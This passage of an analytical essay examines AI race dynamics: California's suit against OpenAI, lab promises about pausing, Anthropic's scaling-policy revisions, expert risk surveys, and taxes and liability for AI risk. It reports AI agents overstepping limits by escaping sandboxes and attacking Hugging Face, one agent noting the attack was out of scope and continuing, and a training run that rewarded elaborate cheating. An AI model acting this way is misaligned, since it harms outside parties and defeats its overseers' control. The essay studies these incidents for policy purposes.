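California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments by AI companies. This is an argument about externalities, and no court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had made 27 of those cases public when the state sued.

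If both numbers are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of OpenAI's cases. The rest may be trivial, since a loss of control can happen without a successful attack or an outside victim. OpenAI knows which cases are trivial, but the state accuses it of withholding the details. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the state and had already published a technical report and commissioned an independent one.

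Disclosure also depends on whether a developer looks for incidents. Anthropic found its April incidents only because OpenAI's announcement in July prompted it to look. Its head of safeguards later told Australia's parliament that a review of hundreds of millions of conversation records had found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. A lab that has reported nothing may be safer than either company, or it may not have looked, so the number of disclosures is a poor way to rank developers by safety.

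### A warning or a faulty set-up

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators called it a major warning that might be the last, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence. On this reading, the agents showed on a small scale what a catastrophic loss of control would involve. They pursued a goal nobody had given them, pooled their work, and kept going for weeks before the people in charge understood what was happening.

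Others see familiar failures of engineering and management. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance that caused OpenAI to miss the warning signs. In its complaint, California rejects talk of "rogue" AI and says the attack was entirely foreseeable, given how OpenAI chose to test its models. Willison found AISI's incident entirely unsurprising because the institute had connected the agents to the internet and disabled their filters.

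The ordinary explanation fits Anthropic's case best. Its models were given a fictional scenario and told to find information hidden on another machine, so they may have mistaken real computers for part of the exercise. The explanation fits the attack on Hugging Face less well. A faulty sandbox explains how the agents could reach another company, but not why they attacked it after noticing that they probably shouldn't. One agent reasoned that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and continued. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

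Better containment would still have prevented most of the damage, though it has proved hard to build. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent got out of its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. Detection was much faster than in June, but the response still depended on someone being available to act.

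None of these incidents came close to an existential catastrophe. Companies can replace stolen passwords, and the copied files were mostly test data and health statistics, though nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a leaked file. The agents were trying to pass tests. To end human control, an AI would also have to keep itself running against determined opposition and gain power over things people need to survive. These incidents provide almost no evidence about whether one could.

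The less likely these incidents would be in a world where AI never becomes an existential threat, the more they should raise anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks that, if one is coming, incidents like these had a 90 percent chance of happening by now. If they also had a 60 percent chance in a safe world, because people configure tests badly, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. If they had a 10 percent chance in a safe world, it should rise to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but people who, like Willison, find such incidents unsurprising are closer to the first case. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, was similarly cautious in the summer, writing that two labs' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

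## What developers say and promise about the frontier and their rivals

Anthropic's delay in November concerned one model. AI companies have also published standing promises about how they would behave in a race, and the wording shows how much of the harm to others each company has agreed to take into account, and when.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said its primary duty was to humanity. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even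 chance of success in the next two years".

The race models suggest that this promise addresses a real problem. In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. A lab that joins the leader has nothing to gain by overtaking it, so the leader no longer has to make that cut. But the joint project could also move faster. In Gan's model, pace rises with the square root of research compute, so a leader that absorbed an equally large lab and put the extra chips into capability research would advance about 41 percent faster. The benefit depends on whether the partners slow down once they stop racing.

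The promise also has large gaps. It applies only when another project is about to finish first, so it requires nothing of OpenAI when OpenAI leads. OpenAI also decides which projects share its values, so if it distrusted all its rivals, it could keep the promise without ever stepping aside. In a close race, it may be unclear which company should step aside. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level on Epoch AI's index.

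The Charter also makes the case for a safety-minded leader. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI's effect on society. Together, the two passages commit OpenAI to compete at the frontier until a developer it trusts is closer to building AGI.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the promise as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which in Gan's terms shrinks the prize for winning. The cap was meant to keep OpenAI from chasing unlimited profit and risking the deployment of something catastrophically dangerous.

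OpenAI's position seems to have changed since then. On 26 April, its chief executive published a new statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that five principles guided its work, including a commitment to resist the concentration of power in a few hands. But the 2018 Charter, with its promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website later that month, so it is hard to say whether the promise still stands.

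Altman hinted at the reason for the change on his personal blog in April. According to Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and thought the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If the main danger is that one project ends up with AGI, helping a rival finish first makes little sense. But sharing the technology does little about the risk of an AI escaping human control, and it gives more people access to dangerous abilities. The 2018 promise was meant to discourage haste, and sharing the benefits more widely does not by itself make anyone slow down.

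### Anthropic and the dispute over Claude 3

In 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to accelerate progress. It also said it had held back its first Claude until the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. The company did not promise in either statement that it would never build the best model.

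In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had long led Epoch AI's index, and that March critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some say that Dario Amodei had privately assured early investors that the company would not advance the frontier. Many employees dispute that anyone made such a promise. Claude 3 conflicts with the spirit of the 2023 statement, but a company can sell a leading model and still keep its research methods private. The stronger accusation, that Anthropic broke a promise to investors, depends on people's memories of private conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

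According to one critic, Anthropic employees who denied the older promise said that the company's real commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that people should hold the company to that. If so, the policy's exact terms matter a great deal.

### The policy before 2026

Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023. It lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to restrict a model's use and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough for that model. It would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the trained weights if it could not keep them secure. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

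A footnote weakened all of this by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then add only a small amount of risk. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

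This exception had grown broader. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, a competitor without protections was enough to invoke the exception.

Under the old policy, Anthropic therefore measured danger against two baselines. To decide whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, it compared the model with the online resources of 2023, no matter how much more dangerous other companies' models had since become. A fixed baseline like this answers Krueger's objection about small steps. But when Anthropic decided what to do about the danger, the footnote let it measure from the current level of risk, so it could find that its model was dangerous and still go ahead.

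### What changed in version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

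The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It now only recommends that the industry as a whole have security good enough to stop most state-backed attackers from stealing the weights of the most capable models. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them, but now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

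Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.0 and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough | Restrict the model and pause further training | No general duty to pause | No general duty, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
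| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own and must argue for regulation | No duty to delay, but Anthropic must explain any reliance on marginal risk | As in 3.0 |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | No special rule | Delay until the safety case is strong or the lead is gone | As in 3.0 |
| Who must approve a step that depends heavily on marginal risk | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board and the Trust | The board and the Trust |

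Anthropic set up the Trust, a body outside the company's management, to help oversee the company. Requiring the Trust's approval is an improvement over version 2.2, which required the board only to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

Anthropic added the sentence about strongly considering a pause in version 3.1, in April. It described the sentence as a clarification, since version 3.0 already allowed the company to pause when it wanted to. That is true, but rivals and the public cannot rely much on a pause that is optional. The delay Anthropic announced in November looks like a use of this freedom, as no security incident forced it.

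### When Anthropic would wait for its rivals

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. In one, Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

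This resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that firms in the model keep waiting for safety after they have drawn level, whereas Anthropic would be free to proceed. If Anthropic had a six-month lead and needed nine months to make its models safe enough, it would wait six months and could then proceed with three months of safety work undone. A typical model has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks. With a lead that short, Anthropic would delay for seven weeks at most, and it might never have the clear evidence that would trigger the delay.

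In the second situation, every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to. If three rivals were careful and a fourth was not, Anthropic would have no duty under this clause, although joining the three careful labs would still remove one source of risk.

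Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any single competitor that adopts a clearly better safeguard, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. The promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and the race models suggest it is among the most dangerous.

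The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. In version 3.4, Anthropic applies the term to a model that could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. It would also apply the term if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double that pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic specified in July that progress at a constant or falling pace does not count, even if it would fall much faster without AI tools.

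This makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but the threshold does not cover other dangers a leader can create. If Anthropic were a year ahead of everyone with a model that could replace a world-class weapons specialist but did not speed up research, the appendix would not require it to wait. Anthropic would still have to apply its usual protections against misuse.

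### Total and marginal risk in the Risk Reports

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model that customers can use and internal models that pose significantly greater dangers from misalignment or automated research. It must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models contribute much more. This partly addresses Krueger's complaint, because Anthropic cannot report only a small marginal risk when the total risk is large.

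If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies carrying on partly by its own small share of that risk, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These duties don't cover how Anthropic's own conduct affects its rivals. The policy defines a marginal analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of those risks may be avoidable, if a rival hurried only because Anthropic was about to launch. A comparison of capabilities and safeguards would leave out the risk created by this pressure, which can be greater than the risk from a lab's own system. Anthropic could include it by adding one question to each report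 about what its rivals would probably have done had it waited.

Outsiders have limited means to check the answers. An external review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. Since July, Anthropic has had to share the full text with at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions of the policy gave it to all staff with ordinary clearance.

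### Why Karnofsky gave up on the promise to pause

Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He helped devise such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, so he knows the subject well but has an interest in the company's success. He writes that the policies were supposed to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal.

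Karnofsky's main practical argument concerns what he calls a grey zone, in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic adopted its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped alone in such a period would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

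Karnofsky also thinks the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have called for protection against state-backed thieves, and he doubts anyone could achieve that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but a safety test is less trustworthy when the people running it have so much to lose from one of the possible results.

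This argument about thresholds is convincing, but the new policy may only have shifted the pressure to the assessment of marginal risk. A company that wants to proceed now has a reason to find that this risk is small. Williams and Freund saw the same temptation in the old exception. Approval by the board and the Trust offers some protection, as does the promise to also report total risk.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that labs are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by the leader as an opportunity rather than a warning. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also be tempted to exploit a rival's pause, so his point seems to be that these companies would not want a joint pause either. If he is right, no show of good faith will persuade them to pause, and only a binding rule will help. He names no companies and offers no evidence,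 and the slowdowns of 2026 were too short to test the claim.

Karnofsky also wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that a company can slow down a little without losing its place, which makes it harder to argue that a limited promise to pause would be pointless. The delay does not refute Karnofsky, since the policy did not clearly require it and it set the company back only slightly. He accepts that stopping alone to sound the alarm might someday be the best option, but he objects to promising it in advance.

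### What the critics say

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more favourable after studying it. They think the old promise was unlikely to produce a pause anyway. Anthropic could have kept it and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option. They value the Risk Reports because dangers can arise before a model's release, and no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

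Their concerns are still serious. A company that paused would send a far more convincing warning than one that reported an unacceptable risk and released the model anyway. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and some may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest promises that would cost little and wouldn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff. Anthropic moved engineers to safety work in November, which is a step in that direction but is easier to reverse than a published minimum.

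Other critics object more to how easily Anthropic changed the policy than to its new terms. Some say that employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people took jobs or gave support because of it. They argue that if a company can rewrite a promise whenever it becomes burdensome, the promise was never a commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says that the policy always allowed for revision and that he has seen few specific examples of people who relied on it.

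The footnote in version 2.2 supports his account of the text, because readers could see that the promise depended on rivals. But the critics have a point about the promise's effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a promise with a well-known exit clause changes those expectations very little. The same caution applies to the promises in the new appendix, which the board can also rewrite.

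Both sides say the companies cannot solve the problem alone. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies." Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

### Whether calls for a common pace protect the leaders

Employees of the frontier companies made a similar point in their July letter, and in September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. Sceptics suspect that established companies want rules that will keep newcomers out.

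The companies would gain from a common rule. In Gan's model, they could switch nearly all their capability-research compute to serving paying customers without any of them losing its place to another. A leading company's endorsement of a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it cares about the public, because a purely selfish company would also have reason to endorse one. The proposal may still be right, since in the model the rule that benefits the labs also makes everyone much safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that having fewer competitors can reduce the danger, though it would also reduce price competition.

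The suspicion is most plausible for rules about procedure. Karnofsky observes that requiring practices developers already follow is much easier than requiring new ones. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' own safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that already employs a large safety team can comply with such a law at little extra cost, while a newcomer has to build the team first. Anthropic recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would reduce this advantage if lawmakers followed the recommendation.

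Other rules would burden the leaders more. A requirement to protect the most capable models from state-backed thieves would apply to the companies that have such models, and Anthropic considers it too demanding to commit to unilaterally. In November, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass humans, which would stop the leader first and let followers catch up. A cap on the growth of every lab's compute would instead keep the labs' relative positions the same, because a lab that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a tenth of it years later.

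## Expert estimates of the harm, and taxes, liability and laws that would charge for it

Anthropic can rewrite its policy and OpenAI can reinterpret its Charter, because nobody outside the companies enforces either document. A tax, a court or a statute could force a lab to pay for the danger it adds to other people's lives, but someone would first have to estimate that danger.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

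The best-known figures come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent.

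AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The median answer had doubled to 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave a chance of at least 25 percent.

The table lists these answers with three others. Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts.

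| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI, if no other catastrophe comes first | By 2100 | 25% |
| Panel of AI experts | May and June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
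| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | An 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% |

The last figure comes from the worked example that Gan also uses, and it assumes a full-speed takeoff. Someone who doubts there will be one could accept the 75 percent and still put the overall risk at a few percent.

Individual insiders sometimes give much higher estimates than the panels. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5 percent chance of a much milder catastrophe by 2050, even if AI progress is rapid.

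### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a financial threshold that Hurricane Katrina would have met, so the result is less alarming than it sounds beside the estimates in the table.

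Experts' estimates change with the wording of the question, even when the event is nearly the same. In the 2023 survey, a second version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. This is one way for the event in the first version to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was higher, at 10 percent. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098. The answers to these two similar questions are 56 years apart, so the researchers probably do not have precise probabilities in mind.

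Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk before the talks began, but these people were interested enough to attend. AI Impacts invited everyone who had recently published at six leading venues, but only 10 percent responded, and its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also draw too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. It is hard to say whether these errors raise or lower the estimates overall.

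Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines that reported the 2023 result as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, omitting that the result also covered disempowerment. A different survey asked researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two findings are compatible, since someone can think extinction 10 percent likely and still worry more about misinformation. But the second makes it harder to describe the whole field as living in fear.

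None of these figures isolates one lab's contribution. The researchers were asked about all future advances by everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come closest, because its experts compared slow progress with rapid progress and estimated a difference of 8 percentage points by 2100. If one lab's next model accounted for one-eightieth of the shift from slow to rapid progress, it would add 0.1 percentage points. That fraction is a guess, and the two scenarios may differ in more than speed.

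Forecasters could apply the same method to a single lab by estimating the risk if Anthropic released its next model on schedule, and again if it waited six months and its rivals reacted as they saw fit. However, people who answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10 percent would struggle to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point.

### How much risk is worth taking

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should go on using AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption that AI brings and δ the yearly chance of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

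g > δv.

Jones puts v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, at about 6 for the United States today. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent existential risk each year, another year of using it brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent. If the risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent, more than the gain, and society should never start using it.

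People value their lives more as they get richer, so v rises and society eventually stops. When it stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much to them as the last, they go on for 40 years, become about 55 times richer and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster than this. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society would stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4.4 percent chance of extinction. Jones adds that longer lives would change the answer considerably, because the benefit of curing disease would then be measured in lives, as the harm from extinction is.

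The model has one decision-maker who bears all the danger and gets all the growth, so it shows what a society might reasonably accept but is little help in predicting what a lab would choose.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on AI risk is justified over a wide range of assumptions, even for people who care nothing for future generations. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

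One percent of American output, which is about $30 trillion a year, comes to $3 trillion over ten years. Cutting the risk to 340 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion, so the spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by at least that much. It would be wasted if safety research did not work. Whether slowing down helps in Gan's model also depends on whether safety research works.

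### The charge on one lab

Suppose a lab's next model adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million expected deaths. If each life is worth $1 million, as in the earlier example of a lab with 5,000 employees, the charge is

0.001 × 8 billion × $1 million = $8 trillion.

The lab in that example would owe $8 trillion, eight times its $1 trillion value. Its $20 billion profit would cover an added risk of only 0.00025 percentage points, or one in 400,000.

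This price depends heavily on the estimate of risk. If three assessors put the added risk at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percentage point, the corresponding charges would be $0.8 trillion, $8 trillion and $80 trillion. A regulator that trusted them equally would charge the average, nearly $30 trillion, and almost all of that would come from the highest estimate. For the same reason, a survey's mean is a better guide to the price than its median, so the researchers' mean of 18.3 percent is more relevant here than their median of 10 percent.

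A charge for harm alone can also stop advances worth making. Suppose a model adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, so the charge is $0.8 trillion, and brings the world $1 trillion in benefits. The world would gain on balance, but the lab would abandon the model because it collects only $20 billion of those benefits. To give the lab the right incentive, the regulator would also have to pay it for the benefits other people receive. Few voters would like paying an AI company this way.

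A lab may also excuse itself by saying that a rival would have done the same. If another lab was certain to add the identical risk two months later, the advance only brings the danger forward. The 8 million people who die in expectation each lose two months out of perhaps 40 remaining years, and the charge falls from $8 trillion to about $33 billion. That is still more than the lab's profit, but the lab no longer owes the other $7.97 trillion, and if the rival can use the same excuse, neither lab does. Krueger's objection to marginal risk applies fully here, and a regulator would do better to charge every lab for the whole risk it creates than to accept each one's account of what the others would have done.

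### Taxing compute

Nobody can measure existential risk, so a government that wanted to charge for it might tax compute instead, since it can count chips. The tax would make every experiment and training run more expensive, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) show in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that this need not lead to slower, safer development.

In their model, firms buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance decides who wins, and safety sets the odds against a disaster that hurts every firm. Performance grows with compute to the power β and safety with compute to the power α, but better performance also makes a system harder to keep safe, to a degree θ. When the firms are identical, dearer compute makes everyone safer only if

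θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both one half, and a tax leads a firm to halve its spending on both performance and safety. Before the tax, the firm had a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If θ is 1.5, that chance rises to 91.5 percent despite the smaller safety budget, because the weaker system is so much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the lost safety research matters more and the chance falls to 88.3 percent. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so we don't know whether the tax would raise or lower the risk. By the same algebra, exempting safety research from the tax should reduce the risk, but labs would then have a reason to relabel capability work as safety.

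Charging the leader most could also make firms less careful by narrowing the gap between them. Jensen and colleagues find that when performance strongly undermines safety, bringing two firms closer together leads both to take less care. But a large enough subsidy to one firm leaves its rivals unable to compete, so it can be careful without falling behind, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. Small subsidies can backfire, even when they go to a firm somewhat more careful than its rivals. A government that gave one company a large advantage would also need to trust it with the result. The model does not let firms enter or leave the race, so it cannot show what would happen if a tax drove some of them out.

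A compute tax also doesn't account for more efficient training methods. A lab that matches last year's frontier with an eighth of the compute would pay an eighth of the tax, although its model might be just as dangerous. Taxing measured capability would fix this, but it would give labs a reason to make their models do badly on tests. A lab could also move its data centres to a country without either tax.

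A limit on risk doesn't require anyone to put a price on the harm. An example from the AI Futures Project would allow each company a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. If three companies each used the full allowance throughout an 18-month takeoff, the total chance would be about 42 percent.

Gan examines whether a lab could obey a similar limit without falling more than a year behind schedule, which is roughly the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. Without safety research, the strongest model in his scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard. Putting all compute into safety would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so the lab would have to spend at least 17 of its 30 available months on safety before finishing that model. The plan is feasible only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes,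 so a regulator could not safely promise today that a lab would meet both the hazard limit and the one-year limit on delay.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models the adoption of a powerful new technology that might cause large damage and that industries cannot easily give up once they depend on it. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, so it should adopt the technology gradually and speed up if the danger starts to look smaller. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Private firms adopt too fast because they ignore part of the damage. A single tax rate for all industries does not fully correct this, since mistakes do more harm in some industries than in others.

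Their argument fits an AI that runs hospitals or power grids. It applies less well to the danger a lab creates before it has any customers. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

### Making labs pay through the courts

Liability needs no advance estimate when the harm is small, because a victim can prove what happened, a court can assess the damage, and the company can pay. This could work for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) explains why it fails for disasters. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay for a pandemic of that size. A company that can lose only what it owns has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability also fails in the case of extinction, because no court,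 plaintiff or money would remain.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that worse outcome. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement here. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

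Suppose a certain kind of failure causes a trillion-dollar disaster once in every 1,000 times and otherwise does $10 million of damage. A company that pays only for the ordinary failures ignores an expected loss of about $1 billion per failure. Under Weil's approach, it would pay $10 million in compensation and about $1 billion in punitive damages after each ordinary failure. The prospect of paying those damages would make precautions worthwhile for the company long before a disaster happened.

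The law would have to change for awards like that to survive. The Supreme Court has said that the ratio of punitive damages to compensation should seldom exceed single digits, and in this example it is a hundred to one. At nine to one, the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages. The Court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would be nearly everyone in an existential near miss.

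The figure of one in 1,000 is harder to estimate than the example suggests. A jury in a Hugging Face case would have to decide how many such break-ins occur for every AI takeover, and the incidents of 2026 provide almost no evidence about that. Some routes to catastrophe may produce no near misses. Large awards would also give labs a reason to hide failures or avoid looking for them. Weil's proposal is strongest for dangers, such as cyberattacks, that regularly produce small accidents, and it would work better alongside a duty to report those accidents.

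Friedman proposes that if one frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. American insurers already cover one another's policyholders in much the same way. The arrangement would give AI companies a reason to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and watch one another for carelessness. A company might take less care if it knew its rivals would pay, so Friedman would normally make them contribute only after it had spent its own funds. He would make an exception for a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough, because its bankruptcy might leave everyone less safe.

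Friedman would set each follower's share of the bill by its riskiness, estimated from figures such as compute, number of parameters and AI revenue. Suppose the leader causes $3 trillion in damage and can pay $1 trillion. If three followers must pay the other $2 trillion and the formula weights them 6, 3 and 1, they would owe $1.2 trillion, $600 billion and $200 billion. An equal split would charge each of them about $667 billion. If the smallest follower were worth $20 billion, either sum would bankrupt it, and the victims would still not be fully compensated.

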